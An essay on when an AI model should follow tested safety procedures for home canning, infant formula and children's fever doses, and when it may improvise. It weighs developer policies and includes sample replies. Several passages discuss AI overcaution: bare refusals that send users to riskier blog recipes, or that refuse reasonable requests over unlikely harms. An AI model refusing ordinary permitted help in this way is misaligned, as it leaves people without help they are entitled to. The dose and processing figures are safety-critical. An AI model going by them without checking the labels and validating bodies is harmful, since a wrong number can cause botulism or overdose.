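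Validating bodies may also be stricter than the evidence requires. People blame an agency if they fall ill after following its advice, but they rarely complain that it advised against canning a soup that would have been safe. VoxEU's *Improving patient care using clinical guidelines and judgement* explains that doctors can cite a guideline as evidence of due diligence in a malpractice case. It adds that no welfare analysis supports the widespread belief that following guidelines is better for society than letting clinicians decide.

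Research on stroke prevention illustrates how hard this question is to settle. Patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, have about five times the usual risk of stroke. The drug warfarin lowers that risk but can cause life-threatening bleeding. A guideline called CHADS2 gives patients one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke. Doctors are supposed to treat patients with high scores. The guideline does not explicitly address the risk of bleeding.

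Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* that most departures from the guideline were unjustified and that stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes. The same economists studied bleeding in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (2025), using records of about 112,000 American veterans. The veterans' estimated risk of bleeding without warfarin averaged 5.0%, compared with 2.7% in the trials. Those who stood to gain most from warfarin also tended to have the highest risk of bleeding.

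The trials were too small to show which patients bled because of the drug, so Abaluck and colleagues tried two assumptions. If the extra bleeding was unrelated to who benefited, none of the doctors in their simulation did better than the guideline. If it rose in proportion to each patient's existing risk, more than 90% did, and the guideline could be worse than treating patients at random. The doctors' judgement was the same in both cases, so whether it beat the guideline depended on how the extra bleeding varied between patients, which nobody had measured.

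The advice to make infant formula with water at 70 °C has a similar weakness. Its modellers estimated how many bacteria the heat would kill but did not weigh that against the risk of scalds, so BfR could reasonably object. The bean times are less open to this objection because overcooking a jar of beans causes no comparable hidden injury. An assistant therefore has more reason to trust a validated procedure if the tests covered the harms it could cause as well as those it prevents.

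### Recognising a real exception

In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared expert judgement with simple formulas for predicting outcomes such as success in training and return to prison. The formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. Other psychologists thought such comparisons missed what was particular about each person. Gordon Allport, for example, denied that an 80% reoffending rate among delinquents from broken homes gives any one of them an 80% chance of reoffending.

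Meehl agreed that some facts should override a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes nearly every week. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But people tend to think they have found such exceptions when they haven't.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied judges who could override an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events. A judge overriding an algorithm is in a different position from an AI system overriding a laboratory, but in both cases the useful question is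 whether the one departing from the rule knows something relevant that its makers didn't take into account.

An assistant will sometimes do better by using its own judgement, when it knows a decisive fact that the procedure doesn't account for. For example, if the label on a baby's specialty formula forbids heating it above 38 °C, the assistant has good reason to depart from the hot-water rule. When canning beans, a user's report that the beans are organic and the cook is careful doesn't justify departing from the procedure, because neither fact changes how heat reaches the middle of the jar. High altitude doesn't justify it either, since the canning tables already allow for it.

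In the cinema example, the fact that overturns the prediction is also enough to make a new one, that the man will stay at home. This is rarely true of household procedures, because recognising an exception takes much less information than writing a procedure for it. Someone with a small electric pressure cooker has good reason to reject the 20-minute time for a pint of beans, but can't work out the correct time from that reason alone.

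Nzwalo and Cliff (2011) explain in *Konzo* that drought can raise the poison in cassava roots beyond what traditional methods remove, so a family could follow its usual method exactly and still be harmed. In Mozambique, village women respond to poisoning during a drought by fermenting the roots in heaps before drying them. According to *Making cassava flour safe using the wetting method*, this leaves about a sixth of the main poisonous compound in the flour, compared with a third after sun drying alone. The women recognised a real exception to the usual method, and their change halved the poison, but this wasn't enough to prevent konzo.

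A newer step, the wetting method, has done better. The cook dampens the finished flour and spreads it out so that cyanide can escape. In *Control of konzo in DRC using the wetting method on cassava flour*, Banea, Nahimana and colleagues taught the method to the women of one large village and found that the cyanide in their flour was below 10 parts per million, the safe level. Chemists improved on tradition by reasoning about it, and then they tested the flour.

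### Users who go elsewhere

The decision rule uses the added chance of harm, so it depends on what the user would do without the assistant's help. Of the 56 salsa recipes that Savoie and Perry found on food blogs, 51 (91%) had too little acid by their benchmark. Suppose an assistant refuses to adapt salsa recipes, and one in five users follows a blog recipe instead. About 18% of users then make a salsa with too little acid. If the assistant had improvised and been wrong 1% of the time, only 1% would have done so.

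On these numbers, refusing is 18 times worse than improvising. Refusing would be safer only if fewer than about 1.1% of refused users turned to a blog. If the assistant were wrong 10% of the time, that threshold would rise to about 11%. The true thresholds could be quite different, because the benchmark for acid may have been too strict and nobody seems to have measured how many refused users go elsewhere. But a bare refusal would be safer than a fairly accurate guess only if very few users went elsewhere.

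This is a strong argument against refusing but a much weaker one against deferring, because a user who gets a tested salsa recipe close to the one they wanted has less reason to look for one on a blog. The argument is stronger if no tested recipe is close enough, because the assistant then has little to offer instead of a guess.

### What stronger AI changes

AI systems now solve scientific and mathematical problems that experts could not solve for decades. The claim that they reason too poorly to understand a canning recipe is no longer plausible, so a case for deference that depends on it will fail.

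However, a mathematical proof follows from its premises, and a computer can check every line. The processing time for a jar of pumpkin soup depends on measurements that aren't in the recipe, so an assistant that reasoned better would still lack them. It could ask the user how thick the soup is, but few households can measure the temperature in the middle of a sealed jar.

A capable assistant could try to calculate a safe time without knowing the exact one. It could assume that the soup doesn't circulate at all, use the slowest plausible rate of heating, and add a generous margin. The result could well be safe, since heating theory erred in the safe direction for the cranberries that Etzel and colleagues tested. But the calculation could be wrong for reasons other than slow heating. In the 1940s, a USDA team found that corn spoiled despite meeting its heat target. The assistant could apply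 the team's higher target for corn to every recipe, and it might then be right, but the user would be relying on an untested calculation when they could freeze the soup instead. The calculation would be more useful to a laboratory, which could use it to decide what to test first.

Better reasoning already helps an assistant apply existing measurements without inventing new ones. The assistant can use the published lethality formula to reject three hours of boiling, or check a label dose against the child's weight. It can also notice when a user's jar, canner or baby falls outside the tested conditions.

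An assistant can also explain why a step matters. John Stuart Mill, whom the University of Notre Dame quotes in reply to Henrich, called a belief held without reasons "a dead dogma, not a living truth". The practical concern is that people drop steps that seem pointless. The cook in Washington State who shortened the canning time for her beans because her house was hot might have kept the canner going if she had known what the last few minutes were for.

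But a partial explanation can be dangerous. Henrich's imaginary mother knew that the procedure removes bitterness, and she used this to justify the shortcut. Someone who hears only that boiling "sterilises the jars" could make the same mistake as the cook in Fresno did with her raw cactus. An assistant should explain both what a step does and what it doesn't do.

Explaining a risk also can't remove people's reasons for taking it. The women in Zaire knew that short-soaked cassava made people ill within hours, but they were very poor and traders were waiting to buy it. Of the 50 women interviewed in the affected region, 58% said they took shortcuts to sell more.

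Even a tested, inexpensive step is hard to keep up when nobody has been ill recently. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* reports that 30–40% of households adopted the method in two Mozambican villages, and fewer in the third. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, where konzo occurs every year, 68–94% did. The researchers attribute the difference to incentives, since the Mozambican villages had few or no new cases in years of normal rain. Yet children in affected parts of Congo can have impaired thinking without paralysis, so a year with no new konzo doesn't prove the flour is safe. An assistant's explanation may matter most to households that have seen no recent cases, because their own experience gives them no reason to continue.

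## What if the procedure is missing, outdated or impossible to follow?

An assistant can defer to a validated procedure only if one exists and the user can still follow it. Many family recipes have no tested procedure, and official procedures change over time and differ between countries. The user may also lack the equipment or have already made a mistake. Official advice covers most of these situations, although some of it is based on doctors' judgement rather than measurement.

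### Recipes that nobody has tested

A cook who dislikes lemon juice in canned tomatoes still needs to add acid when using a pressure canner. Beans need no acid if they are pressure canned, but USDA's pressure times for tomatoes deliver only as much heat as its boiling-water times, according to the National Center for Home Food Preservation's *Acidifying Tomatoes When Canning*. Pints of peaches likewise take 20 minutes in boiling water or 10 minutes at 5 pounds of pressure, and neither process would destroy botulinum spores. USDA could have developed a longer pressure process for plain tomatoes but chose to recommend a little acid instead. UC ANR (2025), the University of California's agriculture division, confirms that there is still no researched process without it.

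This cook has several validated options. The cook can add the acid and hide the taste with sugar, or use a tested recipe for something similar, such as spaghetti sauce with meat. That recipe has no added acid because its developers tested it as a low-acid food, with a longer time under pressure. The simplest option is freezing, which SDSU Extension's *Canning Tomatoes Safely* recommends for long-term storage of anything not made to USDA's directions.

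Freezing also suits the family soup with no tested canning time. It stops bacteria from growing whatever the soup's acidity or thickness, so nobody needs to measure how heat moves through the jar. But it doesn't kill spores. Indraccolo warns in *Botulism*, a newspaper summary of advice from Italy's national health institute, that they can become active again after thawing, so the soup should thaw in the refrigerator and be eaten soon. During a power cut, a full freezer keeps food safe for only about 48 hours if nobody opens it, and a half-full one for about 24, according to CDC's *Special Considerations for Emergencies*.

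The official advice is not to can some foods at all. UNH Extension's *What to Look for When Determining the Safety of Home Canning Recipes* lists elderberries and white peaches, because of safety concerns that emerged after 1994. Researchers worked out how much lemon juice to add to tomatoes, so an assistant shouldn't rely on that amount to make white peaches safe to can. The cook can freeze the white peaches and use yellow ones for canning.

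### Advice that has changed

The rule to add acid to home-canned tomatoes is itself a revision, and Healthy Canning's *Acidifying tomatoes for safe home canning* traces its history. In the early 20th century, advisers assumed that all tomatoes were acidic enough for boiling-water canning. Large surveys in the 1950s raised doubts about this, but researchers lacked the money to follow them up until the 1970s. In 1974, two people died of botulism from home-canned tomatoes and tomato juice, and consumer activists suspected that new low-acid varieties were to blame. Ohio's advisers were recommending added acid by about 1976. USDA added the recommendation to its national guide in 1988, based on research at Penn State.

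The deaths are weaker evidence for the rule than they seem. Investigators concluded that mould or bacteria had grown in the jars and used up the tomatoes' natural acid, either because the cooks skipped the final heating or because a lid did not seal. Mould can do the same to tomatoes with added lemon juice, so acid alone might not have saved those two people.

Measurements of acidity are better evidence. *Why Add Lemon Juice to Tomatoes and Salsa Before Canning?*, by Garden-Robinson, Houge and Smith, reports a pH between 4.93 and 5.20 for 14 tomato varieties, all above the 4.6 limit. The acid concentration at pH 5.2 is a quarter of that at 4.6. Salsa made from the same tomatoes had a pH between 4.72 and 5.00 without lemon juice, and between 4.09 and 4.32 with it. All the tomatoes came from one North Dakota town, so the results don't show that most tomatoes exceed the limit, but they are enough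 to show that a cook can't assume a particular basket is below it.

Advice on steam canners moved in the opposite direction, from caution to approval. An atmospheric steam canner heats jars in unpressurized steam from a shallow pan of water under a domed lid. It needs about 2 quarts of water, while a boiling-water canner needs 16 or more. Extension services had been reluctant to recommend it because there was too little research.

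*Home Processing of Acid Foods in Atmospheric Steam and Boiling Water Canners* (Willmore, Etzel and colleagues, 2015) supplied the missing measurements. The researchers put temperature sensors at the cold spot of jars of applesauce, tomato juice, cranberries and chocolate raspberry sauce, and ran each food at least three times in each type of canner. For the first three foods, the heat's killing effect did not differ significantly between canners. The sauce got less heat in the steam canner, but the researchers traced this to its starting temperature.

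They approved steam canners only for foods with a pH below 4.6 and recipes that a laboratory has tested for boiling water. The cook must start timing only when the steam inside the dome reaches about 212 °F, and must let the jars cool in still air. Cooling supplied between 48% and 95% of the killing effect in these tests, so Clemson University's *Atmospheric Steam Canners Can Provide a Safe Alternative to Boiling Water Canning* rules out even a fan. Penn State Extension's *How to Use an Atmospheric Steam Canner* adds that acidified tomatoes qualify only if they need less than 45 minutes, probably because the small pan could boil dry.

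The old advice is still online. WSU Extension's *Steam Canning* (2021) calls the method "an issue of concern", six years after the study. An assistant that always picks the newer page can still pick the older advice, because the date on a file may only be the day somebody uploaded it. The assistant should check what prompted the change and whether the tests covered the user's food and equipment.

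It also matters whether the advice has become stricter or looser. A cook who follows the outdated warning about steam canners wastes some time and hot water, whereas one who follows a tomato recipe from before 1988 may leave out the acid. So when an assistant can't tell which canning advice is current, the stricter version is the safer choice. Stricter advice isn't safer in every task, as the risk of scalds from hot water for formula showed.

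Sources still disagree about untested steam canners. The University of Wisconsin tested two models, and UW-Madison Extension's *An Update on Safe Use of Steam Canners* (2020) recommends no others. North Dakota State University refers owners of other models to the manufacturer. An assistant doesn't need to resolve this disagreement, because the user can process the same jars in a deep pot of boiling water for the same time.

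### Advice that differs between countries

American and Italian authorities give nearly opposite advice on two common foods.

| | United States | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tomatoes | Add acid | Safe without added acid |
| Tomato sauce with meat | Pressure canner, with a tested recipe | Avoid |
| Plain green beans | Pressure canner | Factory sterilisation only |
| A suspect jar | Boil for 10 minutes as a last precaution, but do not eat food known to be badly underprocessed | Boil for 5–10 minutes and eat at once |

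Italian and American guidance agree that beans need more heat than boiling water can supply, but differ on what equipment a household is likely to have. *Linee guida per la corretta preparazione delle conserve alimentari in ambito domestico* (Anniballi, Auricchio and colleagues, 2016), the Italian guide, treats the equipment for sterilising jars as unavailable at home. Someone in Milan with an American pressure canner and American jars could follow the American times for beans, adjusted for altitude, because heat moves through a jar the same way in both countries. For someone with only an ordinary pot, the Italian rule is the right one, and the American rule would lead to the same answer.

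The disagreement about tomatoes is harder to explain. Italian varieties may be more acidic, but Indraccolo gives no measurements. Italy confirmed 574 cases of botulism from 2001 to 2024, about 24 a year, but the foods most often responsible were olives in water, vegetables and mushrooms in oil, and preserved meat and fish, so those figures are weak evidence about tomatoes either way. Adding lemon juice meets the American rule and doesn't break any Italian rule, so a cook in either country can add it without knowing which authority is right.

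### When the user cannot comply

Someone without a pressure canner can still freeze or pickle the grandmother's beans. The National Center for Home Food Preservation's *Putting A Lid On Green Beans* also suggests drying them.

A parent without a measuring syringe can usually get one from a pharmacist. If the pharmacy has closed, children's chewable tablets are an option for a child who is old enough, because the label gives the dose as a number of tablets. Failing that, a dosing cup is better than a kitchen spoon. If none of these is available, a nurse or pharmacist can help decide by phone whether the medicine can wait until morning.

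CDC's emergency advice on infant formula, updated in August 2026, ranks the options for parents without clean tap water. Ready-to-feed liquid comes first because it needs no water. Next is powder mixed with bottled water, then with tap water boiled for one minute (three minutes above 6,500 feet), and finally with disinfected water. Boiling ranks above disinfecting because most disinfectants are less effective against tough parasites such as *Cryptosporidium* and *Giardia*, according to CDC's *Making Water Safe in an Emergency*. Disinfectant can't make water drinkable if it contains a harmful chemical, and boiling doesn't remove most chemicals, so a parent near a chemical spill needs water from elsewhere.

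The emergency advice relaxes some steps but not the ratio of powder to water. CDC's *Prepare and Store Powdered Infant Formula in an Emergency* lets a parent who has no measuring cup estimate the water from the volume printed on a disposable bottle. For example, if a parent uses half of a 500 ml bottle with four scoops of an American formula that needs 59 ml per scoop, the feed will be about 5% too weak, a much smaller error than leaving out a scoop. A parent without a refrigerator should mix a fresh feed each time, and one without safe water for washing bottles can feed the baby from a disposable cup.

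Water that has been boiled and then cooled won't kill any bacteria in the powder, so higher-risk infants should have ready-to-feed formula if possible. If none is available, the FDA's hot-water method, with a five-minute boil, is meant to kill germs in both the water and the powder.

**No formula in the shops.** In 2022, supply problems and the recall of Abbott's products left many American parents unable to find formula. (Abbott will pay $385 million to settle claims over the recall and shortage, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Abbott to pay $385M to settle baby formula recall and shortage claims* (2026).) The American Academy of Pediatrics published emergency advice, which Abrams, in *With the baby formula shortage, what should I do*, set out for parents:

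| Substitute | For which babies | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Another brand of the same type | Most babies on ordinary formula | No limit given |
| Formula for premature babies | Full-term babies, if nothing else is available | A few weeks |
| Whole cow's milk | Over six months and on ordinary formula | No more than a week |
| Soy milk with added calcium and vitamin D | Close to a year old | No more than a week |
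| Toddler drinks | Close to a year old, if nothing else is available | A few days |
| Formula with extra water, or homemade formula | None | Never |

The Academy also limited cow's milk to 24 ounces a day, according to KERO's *AAP*. The milk has too little iron, and CDC's *Information for Families During Infant Formula Shortages* adds that it has more protein and minerals than a baby's kidneys can handle and sometimes causes bleeding in the gut. The lack of iron causes harm gradually, which helps explain why a short period on cow's milk is acceptable. The Columbian's *Amid baby formula shortage, American Academy of Pediatrics shares new guidance* reports that the Academy considered cow's milk better than diluted or homemade formula for babies over six months.

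The time limits appear to come from doctors' judgement rather than a trial. Mayo Clinic allowed cow's milk for one to two weeks, while the Academy allowed it for one. Mayo Clinic also accepted formula up to about two weeks past its use-by date as a last resort, but Abrams advised against using formula past its date. Such limits are much less precise than canning times, but they come from people who know how babies become ill and who compared the available options.

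For babies under six months, the only substitute on the list is another formula. CDC says they should have only breast milk or formula, and tells parents who can't find any to call the child's doctor. Abrams points out that paediatricians may have samples or know of local suppliers. During the shortage, a doctor's office could also request some of Abbott's limited stock of specialty formulas for babies with metabolic conditions. An accredited milk bank is another possible source.

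Abrams wrote only for the 2022 formula shortage, so an assistant shouldn't suggest cow's milk to a parent whose usual brand has merely sold out at one shop. It should suggest another brand instead. If that brand is imported, the parent needs to check whether the directions use millilitres or ounces.

### When the mistake has already happened

Suppose the user canned the grandmother's beans in boiling water last month and now has 20 sealed jars. The National Center advises discarding them, because the heat was too low to destroy the spores and any that survived have had a month to produce toxin. In Ask Extension's *Too much water in pressure canner*, an extension adviser gives the same advice to someone with improperly canned beans, warns against tasting them, and points to CDC's instructions for throwing the food away and cleaning up safely.

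The user may ask whether boiling the beans before eating them would be enough. USDA treats boiling as a last precaution, not as a way to rescue jars known to be badly underprocessed. It would have to work for all 20 jars, and someone else in the house might one day open a jar for a salad and not boil the beans. Throwing them out is a small loss compared with that risk.

If anyone who ate the beans develops double vision, drooping eyelids or difficulty swallowing or speaking, they need to go to a hospital immediately. Antitoxin works only in the first few days, according to Indraccolo, who also advises handing over any leftover food for testing.

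A jar that was pressure-canned correctly but didn't seal is a different case. Penn State Extension's *Snap Beans* (2020) tells the cook to check the lids after 12 to 24 hours, then put a new lid on any unsealed jar and reprocess it for the full time. An assistant needs to ask what went wrong and when, because "my beans didn't can properly" could describe either situation.

Accidentally giving a dose of medicine twice is a reason to call a poison centre. The instructions on American acetaminophen labels are to get medical help or contact a poison centre right away after an overdose, even if the child has no symptoms. The national number, 1-800-222-1222, is free and available at any hour. Prompt treatment matters because the acetaminophen antidote works best within about eight hours of the overdose.

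The call will often reassure the parents. If both parents of the 12 kg two-year-old gave her 5 mL of syrup, she received 320 mg, or 27 mg/kg, well below the lowest daily ceiling of 60 mg/kg. But if she had already had four doses that day, the total would be six doses, or 80 mg/kg, above even the higher ceiling of 75 mg/kg. An assistant can do this sum, but the result depends on what the parents remember, and neither may know about a dose at nursery or acetaminophen in a cold remedy. It is better for the assistant to give the poison centre's phone number first, then help the parents collect the child's weight, the strength of the liquid and the time of each dose. The poison centre should also decide when the next dose is due.

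### An order of fallback

These cases suggest an order for the assistant to work through when the usual procedure is unavailable:

1. Another validated route to the same end, such as freezing the soup or changing to another brand of formula.
2. An authority's emergency advice, with its limits on age and time.
3. A qualified person who can consider the particular case.
4. The least harmful unvalidated option, labelled as unvalidated.

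A tested option comes before emergency advice because emergency advice involves some extra risk to avoid a greater one. Cow's milk, for example, is acceptable for a week only because the baby would otherwise go hungry or drink something worse. Published advice usually comes before consulting an individual expert because it is available immediately and specialists have already compared the options for most families.

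Calling an expert becomes the first step when the published advice doesn't fit the person or there may already be an injury. Official advice is to call a doctor before giving any substitute to a baby on a specialty formula, and to call the poison centre before doing anything else if a child has had a double dose.

Home canners should almost never reach the last step, because they can freeze the food or throw it away. Parents who run out of formula could reach it. A flood might cut off a family whose baby turns six months old next week, leaving them with no formula and no way to reach a doctor or emergency services. Giving the baby a feed or two of pasteurised whole milk would fall just outside the published age limit, but for much less time than the week allowed for slightly older babies. Nobody has validated this for a baby in that situation, but the Academy preferred whole milk to diluted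 or homemade formula for babies only days older, so it is probably the least harmful choice until help arrives.

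## When should an assistant refuse to improvise, and what should it say?

Developers publish rules for how their assistants should behave. Some are relevant to the grandmother's beans, although their examples involve gas leaks and chainsaws.

### What developers have written

OpenAI (2025) describes the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec. Under one rule, which neither users nor app developers can override, the assistant should avoid advice that could cause "immediate physical harm" if it is wrong. It should instead admit that it lacks expertise, suggest precautions and keep to generic advice. If a user smells gas, it should suggest leaving the house and calling the emergency services or the gas supplier, rather than list steps that end at the main valve in the basement. It should refer a beginner with a chainsaw to professional guidance. If a cook is chopping vegetables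 with a loose grip, it should point this out and recommend a video. OpenAI marks a referral to professional guidance as a violation in the knife example because it "refuses to be helpful".

This rule fits canning badly. Taken literally, it doesn't apply, because a jar may stand on a shelf for months and botulism symptoms typically appear 12 to 36 hours after the meal. If the rule is read more broadly, an assistant could give the chainsaw reply, which would be a needless refusal here, or offer generic advice about clean jars and fresh vegetables that leaves out the pressure canner. None of the examples involves a danger that people control by meeting a published number.

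Under OpenAI's rule on regulated advice, an assistant answering medical, legal or financial questions should give information, leave definitive advice to a licensed professional and add a short disclaimer. The dose printed on a bottle of children's medicine is information on any sensible reading, so the assistant can give it. The rule doesn't cover home canning, which requires no licence.

The Model Spec's general rules about mistakes are more useful here. Under them, an assistant that isn't confident should use a tool, hedge or admit that it can't answer, especially if an error could do real harm. OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one before it. If a wrong canning time does 1,000 times as much harm as a right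 one does good, answering from memory is better than not answering only if the assistant is more than 99.9% sure.

The guideline that an assistant should use "about", round figures or a range for numbers it is unsure of could do harm. An assistant that half-remembers the canning times for green beans might write "about 20 to 25 minutes", and a cook with quart jars, which need 25, could stop at 20.

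OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later revisions of the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision clarifies how an assistant should handle false premises, which might help when a cook asks how many hours to boil beans. The notes don't mention any rule about tested household procedures.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) prefers good values and judgement to strict rules in most situations. It favours clear rules when errors would be so serious that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Canning seems to meet the first condition, because botulism can kill, and the second, because an assistant can't measure the temperature inside a jar. But Claude has to recognise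 for itself that a question about canning beans is one of these cases.

Askell and colleagues warn that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and their list of overcautious behaviour includes refusing a reasonable request because of "possible but highly unlikely harms". Botulism from one household's boiled beans is highly unlikely, since the higher of the two rough American estimates is one case per 150,000 households a year. Askell and colleagues also suggest treating each reply as a policy by imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message. At the estimated rate, 1,000 households boiling their beans would produce about one case in 150 years, so this exercise doesn't settle whether to refuse. The better reason to decline is that freezing the beans costs the user so little, as the expected-loss calculation showed.

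Two other parts of the constitution help more. Claude should respect an adult's decision to do something legal but dangerous, and it should consider consent when weighing a possible harm. A cook who eats the beans alone has accepted the risk, but the guests at the Ohio potluck had not. Claude should also express as much confidence as the evidence supports, even when official bodies disagree. It can therefore defer to the validated procedure and decline to write the recipe, while still telling the user that most people who boil their beans never fall ill.

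Google comes closest to a rule of deference. Its *Policy guidelines* bar Gemini from factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health or safety, and *Our approach* calls for authoritative sources to back answers to informational questions. These rules cover a wrong time for green beans but give less guidance on the family soup, for which no authority has published a time.

A more specific rule would also make answers more consistent. Two neighbours with the same beans and pot should get the same advice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that explicit policies reduce the variation between similar requests, because an assistant sees only the current conversation and rarely knows the user's full situation.

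### Four questions, in order

An assistant could apply the following test to any household request, and stop as soon as an answer settles the matter.

1. Could an error cause severe or irreversible harm? If not, help freely.
2. Would the user notice the error in time to correct it? If so, help freely and describe what to look for.
3. Does safety depend on a measured critical limit? If not, use judgement and give ordinary safety advice.
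4. Is there a validated procedure, and does the request stay within it or its permitted changes? If so, help within those limits. If not, decline the change and offer the nearest validated alternative.

| Request | Where the test stops | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the sugar in a pie | Question 1: the worst outcome is a bad pie | Helps freely |
| Fit a stair gate | Question 2: the parent can pull hard on it before relying on it | Helps, and explains how to check it |
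| Chop vegetables faster | Question 3: safety depends on technique | Helps, and corrects the grip |
| Leave the salt out of canned green beans | Question 4: a permitted change | Gives the tested procedure without the salt |
| Thicken a tested soup with flour before canning | Question 4: a forbidden change | Declines the flour, and suggests adding it when the soup is served |

The words "in time" matter in question 2 because a parent would notice a seizure caused by diluted formula, but only once the baby was already in danger.

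The assistant has to answer these questions itself, and it will sometimes be wrong. When in doubt about question 3, it should assume that the answer is yes. Looking for a critical limit that doesn't exist wastes only a few seconds, because the assistant finds nothing and helps anyway, but if it misses a real limit, it may invent a canning time. Assuming yes shouldn't cause many extra refusals, because the assistant declines a change only at question 4, after it has looked for a tested procedure.

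Some users will hear the reasons and still want to boil their beans. OpenAI and Anthropic both want the assistant to respect an informed decision, so it shouldn't repeat the warning in every message. But it can't give a safe boiling time, because nobody has tested one. If the user asks how long boiling would take in principle, the assistant can give USDA's figure of 7 to 11 hours as an explanation, not as a recipe.

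A user may also paste in the grandmother's recipe and ask only for metric units. In OpenAI's closest example, a user asks for small additions to code that contains a bug, and the assistant makes the additions and points out the bug without fixing it. It could treat the recipe the same way, but the user may share the metric version with a cousin who never saw the conversation, so the warning should go at the top of the recipe itself.

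### Green beans without a pressure canner

Suppose the cook lives at 3,000 feet and has a large stockpot and a family recipe that boils quart jars of beans for three hours. The cook asks how to adjust the recipe for the altitude.

An improvised answer that looks careful might add half an hour for the altitude, making three and a half hours in total, and 2 tablespoons of lemon juice per jar for safety. Water boils at about 97 °C there, and at that temperature the lethality formula gives nearly 11 hours for a 12-log reduction. Acid does stop botulinum spores from germinating, but 2 tablespoons is the amount for a quart of tomatoes, which are already close to pH 4.6. Nobody has shown that it makes a jar of beans acidic enough.

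An assistant might refuse by saying only that home canning can cause botulism and that it can't help. The cook would still have the beans and the recipe, and could go ahead without help.

A good answer could read:

> Canning plain green beans in boiling water isn't safe, even with extra time for your altitude, because the water doesn't get hot enough to destroy botulism spores, and you can't see, smell or taste the toxin. Penn State Extension allows only a pressure canner for these. You can freeze them today with the pot you have. After washing and trimming the beans, you boil small pieces for 2 minutes or large ones for 3, cool them quickly, drain them and pack them for the freezer. If you want jars for the shelf, I can find a tested recipe for pickled beans, which are safe to process in a boiling-water canner. If you can borrow a pressure canner, I'll give you the full procedure once I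 know whether it has a dial or a weighted gauge.

In this reply, the assistant rejects one step and helps with everything else. It explains why in two sentences, because a cook who knows only that "experts advise against it" may trust the grandmother more. It also doesn't give the pressure until the cook has a canner. At 3,000 feet, a quart takes 25 minutes at 12 pounds on a dial gauge or 15 pounds on a weighted gauge, and a cook who sees both pressures before knowing which gauge the canner has could use the wrong pressure.

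### A bottle for a baby born early

A parent writes to an assistant at two in the morning. The baby is three weeks old, was born five weeks early and takes 2 fluid ounces at a feed. The ready-made liquid formula has run out, and the parent has a tin of powder.

An improvised answer might be to boil the kettle, let the water cool until lukewarm and add one scoop for every 2 ounces, as many parents of healthy older babies do. But this baby is a higher-risk infant, and lukewarm water kills almost none of the *Cronobacter* that the powder may contain. The scoop ratio is also a guess, since the assistant doesn't know the brand.

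The reply "Premature babies have special needs, so please consult your paediatrician" is true, but it leaves a parent with a hungry baby and a tin of formula whose label may not explain the hot-water steps.

The assistant should first ask the parent to read out the mixing directions and any warning about hot water, and ask whether the hospital gave feeding instructions. Suppose that the label specifies one level scoop for 2 fluid ounces and has no such warning, that the hospital gave no special instructions, and that the parent has a clean food thermometer. The assistant could then reply:

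> For a baby born early, ready-to-feed liquid is the safest choice because it's sterile, so buy more when the shops open. For tonight, the FDA advises mixing the powder with hot water, at least 158 °F (70 °C), to kill bacteria in it. Put him somewhere safe first, because this water scalds. Boil the water for five minutes. Pour exactly 2 fl oz into the clean bottle and wait until a thermometer in the bottle reads 165 °F. Then add one level scoop, close the bottle and shake it. Let the formula cool to body temperature, then feed him right away and throw away whatever he leaves. Ask his doctor in the morning which formula he should have from now on.

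The 165 °F figure comes from the Cornell tests, and the five-minute boil is the longer of the FDA's two boiling times. A parent without a thermometer would have to rely on the FDA's instruction to let the water cool in the pot for five minutes. In that case, the assistant should admit that such a small bottle may end up below 70 °C.

WHO agrees with the FDA about this baby, but Germany's BfR leaves premature babies to a doctor. The assistant can omit this difference when helping a parent in Ohio at two in the morning, but for a parent in Hamburg it should suggest an out-of-hours medical line along with the hot-water method. If the label forbids hot water, or the hospital's instructions differ from this method, the parent should call the hospital before mixing anything.

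### A fever dose for a 12 kg child

At eight in the evening, an American parent writes that their daughter has a fever and weighs 12 kg, and asks how much children's acetaminophen to give her.

An assistant could apply the 15 mg/kg maximum and suggest 5.6 mL of the standard syrup every four hours. This assumes a strength the parent hasn't mentioned and an age the assistant doesn't know. It also leaves out the daily maximum. A parent who gave this dose around the clock would give six doses, or 90 mg/kg a day, which is about where liver damage becomes the main worry.

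If the assistant only tells the parent to ask a pharmacist, the parent may have to wait until morning for a number printed on the bottle.

It should instead ask, in one message, for the girl's age, any medical conditions, the strength on the bottle, and every medicine she has had in the past 24 hours. The parent can answer in less than a minute. OpenAI generally prefers that an assistant attempt an answer and invite corrections, but not when a wrong assumption would do too much harm. In its example of a blurry photo of a pill bottle, the assistant should ask for the name of the medicine rather than guess that it looks like ibuprofen.

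Suppose she is two years and four months old and otherwise healthy. The bottle contains 160 mg per 5 mL, and she had 5 mL at two in the afternoon and nothing else. The assistant could answer:

> Give her 5 mL now, which is the label dose for a child of 24 to 35 lb. She weighs about 26 lb. Check that the chart on your bottle shows the same amount, and use an oral syringe marked in mL, not a kitchen spoon. If she still needs it, she can have another 5 mL from midnight. The limit is five doses in 24 hours, so she can have at most three more after this one before 2 pm tomorrow. Don't give her anything else that contains acetaminophen, including cold remedies. Call a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days, or sooner if she seems very unwell or you're worried.

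If the parent had answered "20 months", the label would list no dose, and the assistant should instead help the parent phone a doctor or nurse.

### Getting the numbers right

The test and the sample answers are of little use if the assistant then copies the wrong number. It should look up a critical limit each time, even one it could probably recall, and take it from the validating body. A reader can't tell good blog pages from bad ones by looking, as the blogs' salsa recipes showed, though some are right. Common Sense Home's *How to Can Green Beans*, for instance, correctly rules out a water bath unless the beans are pickled.

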